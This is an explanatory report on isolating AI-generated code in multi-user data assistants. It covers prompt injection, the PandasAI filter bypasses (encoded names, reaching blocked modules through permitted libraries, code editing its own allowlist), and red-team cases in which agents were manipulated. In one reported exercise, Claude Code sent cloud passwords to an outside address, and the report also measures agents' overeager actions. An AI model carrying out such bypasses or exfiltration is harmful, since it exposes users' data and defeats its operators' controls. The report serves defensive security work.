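# Per-user sandboxing of AI-generated code, and when to isolate instead of patching bypasses

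## How AI applications come to run untrusted code

Per-user sandboxing runs the code that an AI system writes for each user in a separate environment, with limits on the files, network connections and passwords the code can reach. It matters for a type of application now common in business software. A person asks for something in everyday language, a large language model (a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next) writes a short program to do it, and the application runs that program at once. Below, *AI-generated code* means code that a language model writes in response to a request and an application then runs, usually without human review.

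Developers let a model write code so that they don't have to anticipate every question. Pigment, which sells business-planning software, had given its analysis agent separate tools for a few standard calculations. *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution* (Blondel, Busser and Loisel, 2026) describes how the company then let the model write Python instead of adding a tool for each new capability.

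The price is that the operator's servers run programs that nobody at the company wrote or read. If an attacker can decide what such a program does, the attacker has *remote code execution* (RCE), the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, went through 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and found only 41 that an attacker cannot exploit without a language model somewhere in the chain. So the problem is a small part of AI software's security troubles. But 20 of those 41 came down to running generated code or expressions, and just over half of the 41 carry a critical severity rating. (These are flaws in published components. They say nothing about how often anyone attacks them.)

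### One request, from question to chart

Suppose an analyst uploads a sales spreadsheet to a data-analysis assistant and asks for a bar chart of last quarter's five best-selling products. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* divides a request like this into five steps.

The analyst controls every word of her question. She has logged in, so the application can identify her and determine which data she may see.

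**The prompt.** The application places the analyst's question inside a longer text, the prompt, and sends that to the model. A template in *InsightEval* (2025), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, has slots for the goal, the schema (the description of the table's columns), the location of the data and the question, followed by instructions about the form of the code. The analyst wrote the question, and the operator wrote the text around it. Whoever named the columns also wrote part of the prompt. If the application includes sample rows or a document, so did the people who wrote those, whom the analyst may never have met.

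Products differ on whose permissions apply when the application fetches data for a request. Alation's *Identity and permissions* says that requests to its data catalogue can carry either the user's own identity, so two users may get different results from the same agent, or a role that belongs to the application and is the same for everyone. According to The Agent Stack's *The Data Agent Stack*, OpenAI's in-house data agent takes the stricter approach and lets employees query only the tables they could already read. Lightdash combines the two approaches, according to its *Data access*. The model never accesses the database itself but requests a query, which Lightdash runs over a connection that belongs to the whole project. By default, filters tied to the individual user narrow the results, but these filters don't apply when a user with the right to do so switches on raw database queries.

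The model returns a Python program. At Pigment, a typical one sorts a table of populations, picks the three largest values and prints their share of the total. Everyone whose text entered the prompt has had some influence on the program. It is still only text, so it has no permissions and can do no harm until it runs.

**Execution.** In the simplest design, the application passes the program to a Python interpreter inside its own server process. The program then has whatever access that process has, even if the request came from a retail analyst with rights to only one spreadsheet. Careful teams miss this, because a strict check on which tables the analyst may query does not limit what a program can do once it is running on the server. The application may also run code several times for one question. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a model using the company's Python tool can keep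 rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works.

The application sends the resulting chart to the analyst's browser, under her login. At Pigment, the answer is whatever the program printed, so anyone who influenced the program also influenced what the analyst sees. If the attacker is the person asking, they can use the answer to extract stolen data.

### Why the operator's own model is not a trusted author

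We normally trust a program because someone trustworthy decided what it should do. The operator of an AI application picks the model and writes the template, but a good part of what the generated code does depends on input from outside. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues that because the model follows instructions from an untrusted input, its code is untrusted as well.

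In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that a better model or a stricter template would solve this. He is writing about *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, whether a user types it or it is hidden in material the model reads. SQL injection is an older attack that inserts commands into a database through a form field. Developers can stop it almost completely, because databases accept the command and the user's values separately and never treat a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next piece. Training and special markings make an attack harder, but he thinks there may never be a complete fix.

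He passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is useful as a design guide because it supports giving the code only the files that the request needs. Applied literally, it would restrict the assistant too much. If the analyst's spreadsheet came from a supplier, the code could see only what the supplier may see, and she could not compare the spreadsheet with her own sales.

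### Attackers, poisoned documents and plain mistakes

Harmful code can come from a *malicious user*, who has an account and types the attack into the question box. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a risk overview for industry and public authorities, describes a website that solves maths problems by generating code. An attacker words a problem so that the resulting program encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried this class of attack on 51 applications. Sixteen let them run code of their choosing, and 14 of those gave them full control of the server. Many of the 51 were experimental, and both models and applications have changed a lot since, so 16 in 51 is not a reliable estimate of today's rate. The attacks took the same route as the retail analyst's request, from question to prompt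 to code to server.

With an *injected document*, the user is honest and may well be the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. For a data assistant, the hidden instruction would be in a spreadsheet, a web page or a batch of customer comments. Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, simulated a case using posts from the social network X, which programmers often collect for analysis and which anyone can write. Vetting every customer does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the operator.

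An *honest model error* can cause harm without an attacker. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) lists hypothetical accidents in which generated code could overwrite files, use up memory, or leak private data. Blondel and colleagues report a similar but harmless error that Pigment's engineers observed. The model tended to add import statements, which load extra software libraries, however the engineers worded the prompt to prevent it. A model that cannot reliably leave out a line of code in ordinary use is poor protection against an attack.

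*SandboxEval* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model's developer has deliberately trained it to insert malicious code. This is probably the least likely of these risks for an operator who buys a well-known model, and the same limits on running code would help against it.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for applications built on language models. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean attacks reach the public record. OWASP may be right, but its explanation is difficult to check, and a sceptic could take the same low count as a sign that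 practitioners overrate the danger. The case for isolation depends only partly on the answer, because a program that uses up all the memory by mistake also needs to be contained.

### What one shared process holds

The following sections use one example service, a data-analysis assistant, with figures invented for illustration. It has 1,000 users in 20 tenants of 50 users each. A *tenant* is a customer organisation that shares a service with other customers, and the analyst's retail company is one of them. At peak, the service handles 400 sessions an hour, each with five minutes of actual work. One host (a server) can run up to 25 sandboxes.

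A *session* is a continuous period of one user's work, during which files and variables persist between requests. The analyst can ask for the chart, then ask for it again by region, without uploading the spreadsheet twice. Commercial services set different time limits. OpenAI's environments expire after 20 minutes without use, while Microsoft's *Code Interpreter* gives a session one hour by default, with a 30-minute idle limit. Microsoft's service also opens two sessions if an agent runs code in two conversations at once. Code usually runs for only part of a session, because users stop to read the results.

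Suppose the example service runs everyone's code in one process. At the peak, about 33 sessions are doing work at any moment (400 sessions × 5 minutes ÷ 60 minutes). Their spreadsheets and intermediate results are in the same memory as those of users who have paused, and the analyst's code could read or alter any of this data.

The process also holds a database password for fetching data and an access key for calling the model, neither of which belongs to any user. Most of the applications that Liu and colleagues examined kept the access key in the server's environment variables, which are settings that any code in the process can read. The researchers also used code execution to rewrite the main program file in a local copy of a real application. They could then change the answers that other users saw, or collect the access keys those users typed in, while the application appeared to work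 normally.

*Blast radius* is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after one successful attack. If the database password opens the records of all 20 tenants, one analyst's request can expose the data of all 1,000 users, including people who have not logged in for a month, so the blast radius here is far larger than 33 sessions. Such passwords belong in the *control plane*, the parts of a service that start environments, route requests, hold credentials and set permissions. In a single-process design, the control plane and the analyst's code share memory.

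### The vocabulary of the defences

A team can inspect code before it runs or limit what the code can reach while running. Inspection works only if the inspector recognises the danger. Pigment uses a filter to quickly reject obviously unsuitable code, but relies on the infrastructure to limit what the code can reach. Examples in this report come from the analyst's service unless the table names another.

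| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Checking, filtering or rewriting generated code before it runs, to remove dangerous operations | A filter rejects any program that contains an import statement |
| Bypass | An input that achieves a forbidden effect despite sanitization | The filter blocks a module by name, and the code reaches it through an approved library |
| Bypass patch | A change that blocks one reported bypass and leaves the design as it was | Developers add that one route to the filter's list |
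| Structural safeguard | A limit on what running code can reach, which something outside the code enforces however the attacker writes the attack | The host gives the code no network connection |
| Sandbox | An environment that restricts the files, network, processes and credentials available to the code inside it | The analyst's code runs beside her spreadsheet, with no passwords present |
| Escape | Code inside a sandbox gaining access to something that the sandbox should put out of reach | The analyst's code reads the host's own disk |
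| Kernel | The core of an operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network | Opening the spreadsheet is a request to the kernel |
| MicroVM | A small, fast-starting virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own kernel | Firecracker, which NVIDIA describes as robust but demanding in resources and engineering |
| Egress allowlist | The list of network destinations that code in a sandbox may contact | One entry, for the service that delivers the user's files; Pigment permits no destinations at all |
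| Warm pool | A stock of started but unassigned sandboxes, ready in advance to avoid start-up delay | Ten empty sandboxes wait for the morning's first users |

Writers use "sandbox" differently. Liu and colleagues use it for the keyword and function restrictions inside PandasAI, an open-source library that turns questions about tables into Python, even though attackers could bypass those restrictions from within the code. Under the definitions in the table, these restrictions count as sanitization.

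## Why filtering generated code fails: the PandasAI case

PandasAI's developers restricted what generated code could do, researchers found ways around the restrictions, and the developers added more restrictions. The public record of this exchange runs from April 2023 to March 2026. During that period, the developers removed their filter settings and told users to rely on a sandbox.

The company SinaptikAI makes the PandasAI library. In ordinary use, a developer connects PandasAI's agent to a language model and a database, and the agent turns each question into Python or SQL and runs the result. This description comes from *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The code runs in the same process as the library, as it does in the example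 service.

Version 2 of PandasAI had an allowlist of seven libraries that generated code could use. They were for tables and arithmetic (pandas and numpy), charts (matplotlib and seaborn), dates, and two common data formats (json and base64). PandasAI's *Custom whitelisted dependencies* said that these libraries "are sandboxed", so malicious code could not run on the server. But the restriction worked inside the process it was protecting. The same page warned that if a developer added another library, attackers could run any code through it. PandasAI also had protections against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

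### How NVIDIA's testers got past the filter

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, came across PandasAI during a routine review of an internal analytics tool. In one demonstration, NVIDIA replaced the language model with a few lines of code that returned the same prepared program whatever anyone asked, so that the test covered only PandasAI's own restrictions. The demonstration asked which five countries had the highest sales, but the prepared program contained hidden code to open the computer's calculator. Opening a calculator is harmless, but the same gap would let an attacker start any program the server process has permission to start.

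Against a live model, an attacker also has to get the model to write the program. NVIDIA's testers did this with prompt injection. They also got past a guardrail that separately checked whether a question suited the tool.

The filter's main weakness was in the libraries it permitted. A large library such as pandas imports other libraries, some of which can run operating system commands. The filter stopped generated code from importing those libraries directly, but the code could still reach them through a permitted library that had already imported them.

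The testers could also use encoding to bypass the filter. A filter that searches for a forbidden name will miss it if the program stores the name in encoded form and decodes it while running. Python offers many ways to do this, and one of the seven permitted libraries, base64, encodes and decodes data. It was probably permitted because web applications often use base64 to embed images such as charts.

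The testers also manipulated context, so that the model or the filter worked from false information. In one attack, text in the question was disguised as finished work from an earlier step, which the model only had to repeat. In the calculator demonstration, the generated code added a function to the filter's list of permitted functions and then used it. It could do so because the list was in the same memory as the code.

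The CERT Coordination Center warns that an attacker could use the flaw, CVE-2024-12366, to take over the machine, keep access to it, or move on to connected services. It attributes the flaw to the difficulty of separating code from data in AI chatbots, and to PandasAI treating all code from its agent as trusted. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2024-12366*, 2025).

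### A fix in 19 days and a new bypass after 132

PandasAI's problems began more than a year before NVIDIA's report. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) records that attackers could run code through the question box in versions up to 0.8.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-447* (2026) covers a related flaw in versions up to 0.8.1, which let attackers run code through `_is_jailbreak`, a function apparently meant to detect attacks.

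An attacker could exploit the next flaw through a table of data, without using the question box. NVD's *CVE-2024-23752 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the attacker could put a plain-English description of the desired code in the table, and a PandasAI feature for producing synthetic data would turn it into Python and run it. This is the injected-document attack. In the example service, the table could be a supplier's spreadsheet that the analyst uploads in good faith. According to the entry, the developers had already tried to restrict code execution after the 2023 flaw.

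| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | A researcher from outside NVIDIA reports the initial issue publicly |
| 21 August 2023 | GitLab publishes its advisory on the question-box flaw |
| January 2024 | The flaw involving English text in a data table enters the public catalogue |
| 27 June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further issues to PandasAI's maintainers |
| 16 July 2024 | The maintainers release changes that address NVIDIA's demonstration |
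| 22 October 2024 | NVIDIA asks the CERT Coordination Center to coordinate disclosure |
| 20 November 2024 | The maintainers confirm that their changes address the initial demonstration |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA sends a new demonstration that gets past the changes |
| 11 February 2025 | The CERT Coordination Center issues CVE-2024-12366 |

The PandasAI maintainers answered NVIDIA's report within 19 days, and NVIDIA thanks them for their responsiveness. On 20 November they confirmed that they had dealt with the demonstration they knew about, and NVIDIA's timeline gives no reason to doubt this. Five days later they had a different demonstration. The patch for the first bypass had left attackers free to look for another way to get the same effect.

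For at least the 132 days between the July changes and the November demonstration, anyone who had installed those changes and considered the matter closed was still exposed. NVIDIA gives the date on which it shared the new demonstration but not how long its testers worked on it, so the 132 days are not a measure of how long it takes to find a new bypass.

NVIDIA has an interest in its conclusion, since its account recommends sandboxing and names NVIDIA products that help with it. But the finding has support beyond NVIDIA's account, because the maintainers worked with the CERT Coordination Center on the CVE.

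### What the maintainers changed, and where the library stands

Release notes collected in Safety's *Pandasai* show the filter getting more elaborate. Version 2.2.15 refined the search for malicious keywords, which had been flagging harmless phrases such as "through osmosis". Version 2.4.0 limited the permitted libraries to specific functions. That was a sensible response to the library problem, but it wasn't enough, since the CERT Coordination Center counts every version up to 2.4.3 as vulnerable. GitLab lists versions up to 2.4.2 as vulnerable and doesn't list a fixed version.

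The maintainers also added a security setting with three levels: standard, advanced and none. Another option was a check by a language model to identify whether a user's query can generate malicious code. PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes this check as a test version that may require a licence. NVIDIA believes attackers can get past it too.

The optional sandbox was a structural safeguard. It runs generated code in a Docker container, a packaged environment with its own files and a restricted view of the host. According to PandasAI's *Privacy & Security*, the container has no network access and strict limits on computing resources. An attacker who gets a forbidden operation past the filter then performs it inside the container, away from the application's memory and passwords. (How strong a container is compared with a virtual machine is a separate matter.)

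Version 3.0.0, released on 7 October 2025 according to Snyk's *pandasai*, brings the maintainers close to NVIDIA's position. PandasAI's *Migration Guide* says the security setting and the option to extend the allowlist are gone, and the sandbox environment now handles security.

PandasAI's sandbox does not start by itself. The developer has to install a separate package, have Docker running, start the sandbox in code and pass it along with the question. The test examples in the migration guide leave it out. PandasAI strongly recommends the sandbox for untrusted input, sensitive data, production use and multi-tenant services, which together cover almost any commercial data assistant. A team that upgrades and changes nothing else therefore loses the old security setting without gaining isolation.

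Two more flaws, both affecting versions up to 3.0.0, became public in March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that executes generated code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4997* (2026) describes one in a function that decides whether a database query is safe, so a filter was again at fault. INCIBE rates both as medium on the newest severity scale, far below the earlier flaw's 9.8. Working attacks for both are public, and the vendor did not reply to the people who reported the flaws. Two months earlier, Snyk had listed no known security issues for 3.0.0.

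PandasAI may no longer be maintained. beam's *Is sinaptik-ai/pandas-ai still actively maintained?* (2026) dates the last code change to 28 October 2025. beam is an automated tracker, so this is weak evidence, but the date is consistent with the unanswered reports. Anyone running PandasAI now should assume that the next bypass will not be patched.

### Why reading a program does not reveal what it will do

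This problem affects filters in general, not just one small company's, as a harmless example shows. Suppose the operator of the example service decides that generated programs must not compute the maximum of a column, so the filter rejects any program that contains the word "max". The analyst then asks for her best-selling product.

The model writes a program that sorts the products by sales and takes the last one, so the user gets her answer without the word "max" appearing in the code. If the operator bans sorting, the program can call the standard pandas summary of a column, which includes the maximum. This is a small example of the library problem, in which a permitted function performs the forbidden operation. If the operator bans the summary as well, the program can flip the sign of every number and look for the minimum.

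The program can also call the forbidden function itself without writing out its name. Python looks up names while a program runs, so a program can join "m" and "ax" and call the function with the resulting name. It could even read the name from a cell in the spreadsheet. The name would then appear nowhere in the code, and even a perfect reading of the code would not reveal which function it will call.

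An operator can keep adding rules, but each one makes the assistant less useful. The analyst has already lost sorting and summaries, which is most of what she wanted it for. Filters that match text can also reject harmless questions while missing dangerous programs. PandasAI's trouble with "osmosis" probably arose because the word begins with "os", the name of the Python module for operating-system functions.

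Allowlists are better than lists of forbidden words because they block anything the developer forgot to consider. PandasAI's allowlist still failed because each of its seven entries admitted a large body of code.

### Python's own developers gave up on this

Python programmers were trying to run untrusted code safely years before language models wrote any code. Python once included a module called *rexec*, which, according to its official documentation, gave untrusted programs restricted versions of basic functions and access only to modules that its developers considered safe. Python's developers disabled it in version 2.3 and removed it in Python 3, and the documentation warns of known vulnerabilities. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *recec & Bastion* attributed part of the problem to the convenient new features Python kept gaining, many of which opened new holes. A restriction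 that worked in one version of Python could therefore fail in the next, even if nobody had changed it.

Victor Stinner, who contributed to Python's core, tried again with a project named pysandbox. He planned to keep most of Python, hide the dangerous functions and run untrusted code in a separate namespace (the set of names that code can refer to). Colleagues told him that earlier attempts had not been secure. In *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) conceded that the design relied mostly on a list of forbidden things, so anything he left out would be a vulnerability. After three years of work, in *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) told Python's developers that it was "broken by design" and that he had needed to find this out for himself despite the warnings.

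Stinner's reasons included usefulness as well as security. Nelson (2013), replying in the same thread, quotes his account of what the protections had done to the language. Programs could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures, and developers could not pass objects into the sandbox. Stinner thought nobody could use pysandbox in practice for anything more complex than a small sum. In-language restrictions can be made tighter and tighter, but eventually the language can do little more than simple arithmetic. A company that lets a model write Python to answer unexpected questions would defeat that purpose by restricting the language so far.

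When another developer published a restricted Python in 2016 and invited people to break it, Stinner found many faults. The developer had blocked access to hidden parts of objects and analysed each program's structure before running it. This is more thorough than a keyword search, but Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, replied that it was still not enough. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes Stinner's explanation that the part of Python a program can see may look tiny while the code behind it is huge. The type for ordinary text alone accounts for about 20,000 lines.

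These projects could intervene while a program was running, when its names and values exist, whereas a filter on generated code can check only the text before it runs. If people who knew Python's internals could not contain hostile code even with that advantage, a filter is unlikely to do better.

The developers advised putting the restriction outside the language. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Tismer, 2013) quotes a 2013 exchange in which Nick Coghlan said that an operating-system sandbox was more secure, though not portable between systems. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, answered that he didn't believe in portable security. He also praised Stinner for publicly declaring defeat, since negative results need publishing too. The *pysandbox* repository now has a notice advising visitors to run Python inside a sandbox, "not the opposite".

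### Asking another model to check

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can judge what a program is for. A decent model reviewing the program that joined "m" and "ax" would see at once what it was doing. So it is reasonable to hope that the PandasAI maintainers' model-based check was the right idea and only needed a better model.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of red-team attacks on companies' internal AI agents, many of which were connected to a chat system. Some operators had a second model review commands, some used a list of permitted commands, and some relied on the agent's model to refuse. The red team found that all of these gave limited protection.

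The testers often succeeded just by claiming to be debugging or to be an administrator. They also led agents on gradually, over many messages, until a request that would have looked suspicious at the start seemed like the next step. Ordinary-looking tasks, such as installing a software package, worked too. A reviewing model tends to approve an installation because programmers install packages routinely, but doing so can run any code the package's author put in it. This resembles the PandasAI bypass, except that the bypass used an approved library rather than an approved task.

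NVIDIA shows that these attacks work on real systems but not how often, because it reports no success rates and does not say how many agents it tested. It acknowledges that the newest models are harder to manipulate, but says testers with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all of them.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Code, the company's agent that writes and runs code on a programmer's own computer. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check replaces many of the requests for the user's approval. The check catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted, before they happen, and misses about 17%. The measurement involved no attacker, so it is evidence about accidents but only weak evidence about attacks.

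Anthropic's other figures do involve attackers. In a prompt injection test by the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack between tries. These figures measure whether attackers can manipulate the agent's own model. They don't measure a separate reviewer of generated code, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

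Still, the gap between 0.1% and 5–6% matters to anyone who runs a service with user accounts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. Persistence alone could therefore account for the increase, even if attackers learned nothing from failed attempts. A user of the example service can easily ask 100 questions in a week. Suppose ten of the 1,000 users were hostile and made 100 attempts each, and Anthropic's 5–6% rate applied to each of them independently. The chance that at least one succeeded would be between 40% and 46%. In a single shared process, one success would be enough to expose all 20 tenants. These assumptions are crude (ten determined attackers is a lot for a business service), but the calculation shows how a low chance of success per attempt can become a high chance of a breach for the whole service.

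Anthropic also found a case in which the model layer gave almost no protection. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine instructions, a request to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise used only one prompt, so this is not a general success rate. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference point, and here the instructions came from the user, so nothing looked out of place. The same problem applies to a data assistant with a malicious user, where the instructions always come from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

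### Asking the user to approve

An application can also ask users to approve each action before it runs. Claude Code originally did this for anything beyond reading files. According to Anthropic's usage records, users approved about 93% of the requests.

Most of the requests may well have been harmless, so that figure does not show that people were careless. Anthropic does not say how many harmful requests users approved, which would settle the question. But it reports that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks. Part of its remedy was a sandbox on the user's machine that blocks network access by default and limits where the agent can write. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, so users are more likely to read the remaining ones properly.

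Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can at least understand what they approve, but a retail analyst asking for a chart probably can't read Python. Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, a fixed boundary because typical users lack the expertise to judge an exception.

More fundamentally, user approval protects the user from the model but leaves a multi-user service open to attack by its own users. An attacker who gets the assistant to write a harmful program will approve it. Approval can help when the user is honest and the attack is hidden in a document, but only if the user understands the code and is still reading the approval requests. An operator could have its own staff approve each program instead, but at 400 sessions an hour the example service would need a large team of programmers.

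### What a filter is still good for

Filters still work well against code that nobody has disguised. When a model mistakenly adds an import that the application doesn't allow, it writes the import in the usual way, so a simple check finds it. The application can then quickly reject the program and ask for another, without starting an environment to run it. A check by a model can catch subtler accidents, and stopping five out of six overeager actions is useful.

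Filters also stop attackers who copy published attacks. NVIDIA thinks that filtering for known bad patterns reduces opportunistic attacks, even though a determined attacker will find a way through. The July 2024 changes to PandasAI, for example, would have stopped someone who tried the original demonstration unchanged on an updated system.

So Pigment's arrangement, a quick filter backed by isolation, is sensible. When a filter is the only defence, its developers have to reject anything doubtful, including some honest users' questions. With isolation behind the filter, they can drop the rules that mostly produce false alarms, so that questions like the analyst's about osmosis are no longer refused.

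## Deciding what to separate: tenants, users, sessions or single runs

Code can use everything inside its own sandbox, so users who share a sandbox have no protection from each other. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* calls the sandbox "the smallest unit of trust". Separate Linux accounts within one Cloudflare sandbox don't add protection, because every process there has administrator privileges.

An operator has to decide who shares a sandbox with whom before choosing any technology. The example service could start one sandbox per tenant, user, session or *run* (a single execution of a generated program).

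| One sandbox per | Keeps apart | State that carries over | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The 20 customer organisations | Files and variables of everyone in the organisation | Colleagues who may all see the same data |
| User | The 1,000 individual users | One person's files, across all their sessions | Long projects that use only material the person trusts |
| Session | Each conversation, including two by the same person | Files and variables, until the session ends | Analysis with follow-up questions |
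| Run | Each program | Nothing, unless the application copies it in | One-off calculations |

In November 2025 AWS added a tenant mode to Lambda, its service for running short programs on demand. Customers attach a tenant identifier to each request, and AWS (2025) promises that an environment belonging to one tenant will never handle another tenant's requests.

AWS demonstrated the mode with a program that counts its own requests. Two calls for tenant A returned 1 and then 2, and a call for tenant B returned 1. The count started over for B, but A's second call used what the first had left in memory. If the analyst had made A's first call and a colleague in another department the second, the colleague's code could have read her data in the same way. The analyst has rights to only one spreadsheet, so her company clearly restricts what each employee can see. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*,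 the identifier can also stand for an individual end user, which would fit the example service better.

A new sandbox for every run leaves an attacker very little to find and no place to leave anything for a later run. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* comes close to this by default. It creates a new container for each request to the model, though the model may run several commands in it before answering. But the application then has to supply everything again. When the analyst asks for her chart by region, it must copy the spreadsheet into another empty sandbox and redo any data cleaning, which is tedious over an afternoon of follow-up questions. Developers can avoid this by sending back the ID of the earlier container, which gives them a sandbox per session.

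### When one user needs more than one sandbox

A sandbox per user separates users from each other, but one user's sessions can still contain material from people with very different interests.

Suppose on Monday the analyst uploads a supplier's spreadsheet containing a hidden instruction. The model follows the instruction, and the resulting code gets past the filter and alters a settings file that Python reads whenever it starts. The analyst gets her chart and notices nothing. On Thursday she opens a new session to compare prices from several suppliers, and the planted code runs first. It can skew the comparison in one supplier's favour even without a network connection. The code never escapes the sandbox or touches another user's data.

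NVIDIA warns about files that another process will execute later, such as shell startup files and developer tools' configuration files. An attacker only needs to write to one of these files to get code run. NVIDIA's red team also got agents to edit their own memory and instruction files, and used the edits to make the testers look like authorised users.

ChatGPT had a weakness of this kind. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security research blog, explains that each user had one container for Code Interpreter, the feature that runs Python. Everything the user opened shared that container, including custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other people configure and publish. If a user uploaded a file of personal finances to ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read and overwrite the file. The blogger reported this to OpenAI in November 2023 and asked for a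 separate container for every GPT session. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024.

*Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply attributed to OpenAI. If it is genuine, OpenAI provided at most one sandbox per user, so files from concurrent sessions could overlap, and it considered this surprising but without security impact. That judgement is fair as long as the user is the only party to all of the sessions, but a GPT built by a stranger or a spreadsheet from a supplier introduces another party.

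Products that promise to keep users apart therefore have a good reason to isolate sessions instead. Another reason is that a cloud provider usually doesn't know who an application's users are. It receives an identifier from the application and keeps a sandbox for that identifier. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* suggests using the user's ID for a web application and the conversation's ID for a chatbot, so the same product isolates users or conversations depending on which ID the developer passes. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each session in AgentCore, the company's platform for running AI agents, gets its own microVM. AWS tells customers to use different session IDs for different users or conversations.

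For the example service, a sandbox per session is the sensible default. The spreadsheet stays available for follow-up questions, and Monday's tampering is deleted with that session's sandbox, unless something copies it forward. Podala Narasimha (2026), an independent researcher, also recommends short-lived sandboxes for each session in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, but he argues for them without reporting measurements. He points out that an agent's long-term memory can carry injected text into later sessions even if every sandbox is new.

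### How many users one bypass exposes

One bypass exposes all 1,000 users in the single-process design, 50 users with a sandbox per tenant, and one user with a sandbox per user. The last two figures apply only if each sandbox contains just its own users' data and no password that gives access to other users' data.

Sandboxes can fail too. Suppose that 1% of bypasses also lead to an escape, and that the host is running sandboxes for 25 different users at the time. The expected exposure per bypass is then:

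0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.24 users

The 1% is purely illustrative, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If *p* is the share of bypasses that lead to an escape, the expected exposure is 1 + 24*p*. At 10% that comes to 3.4 users. Even if every bypass led to an escape, it would be 25 users, half of what a tenant sandbox exposes with no escape at all. (Code can escape from a tenant sandbox as well. All 20 of them could fit on one host, in which case the figure at 1% is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 59.5 users.)

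The result depends much more on the assumption that an attacker who reaches the host can't get any further. If the host held a control-plane password for every tenant's records, an escape would expose 1,000 users instead of 25. The expected exposure would rise to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 users, a larger increase than a tenfold rise in escapes would cause. At least in this example, removing such passwords from the hosts reduces exposure more than a modest improvement in the sandbox would.

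The average also hides uneven outcomes, since 99 out of 100 bypasses would expose one user each and the other would expose 25. The formula treats escapes as random, but an attacker who has found a working escape can reuse it from a new session, perhaps on another host, so 1.24 does not predict the damage from one determined attacker.

If the attacker is a malicious user, the one exposed user is the attacker, who could see that data anyway. The expected number of other people exposed is only 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, compared with 999 in the shared process. If the attack came in a document, the one exposed user is a real victim.

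Sandboxes per user, per session and per run each expose only one user if the attacker can't escape, but they differ in how much of that user's work the attacker can reach. If an analyst holds 40 sessions in a month, each with its own spreadsheet, a per-user sandbox that keeps everything will contain 40 spreadsheets by the end of the month, while a per-session sandbox will contain one.

### Tying each request to the right sandbox

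All of this arithmetic holds only if each request goes to the correct sandbox. If the application sends a stranger's request to the analyst's microVM, the stranger can get the analyst's data even if the microVM itself is perfectly secure.

AWS leaves AgentCore customers to prevent this on their own servers, stating that AgentCore "does not enforce session-to-user mappings." AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains that AgentCore checks whether a session ID has a valid format, but not whether it belongs to the caller. Many applications call AgentCore through a single AWS identity on behalf of all their users, so AWS cannot tell those users apart. If such an application accepts session IDs from the browser, a logged-in user can send someone else's ID and enter that person's session.

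In the example service, the server should handle the analyst's request for a chart like this:

1. It checks her login and takes her user and tenant numbers from the login itself, ignoring any that her browser sends separately.
2. It looks up the conversation in a table on the server, which records the owner and the sandbox of every session.
3. If the conversation belongs to someone else, it refuses the request. If the conversation is new, it creates a random session ID and records it under her name.
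4. It sends the code to the sandbox itself, so her browser never handles the session ID.

The same check has to cover uploads, downloads and file listings. On Azure these go through separate addresses but use the same session identifier, so a developer who protects only the address for running code leaves the files exposed.

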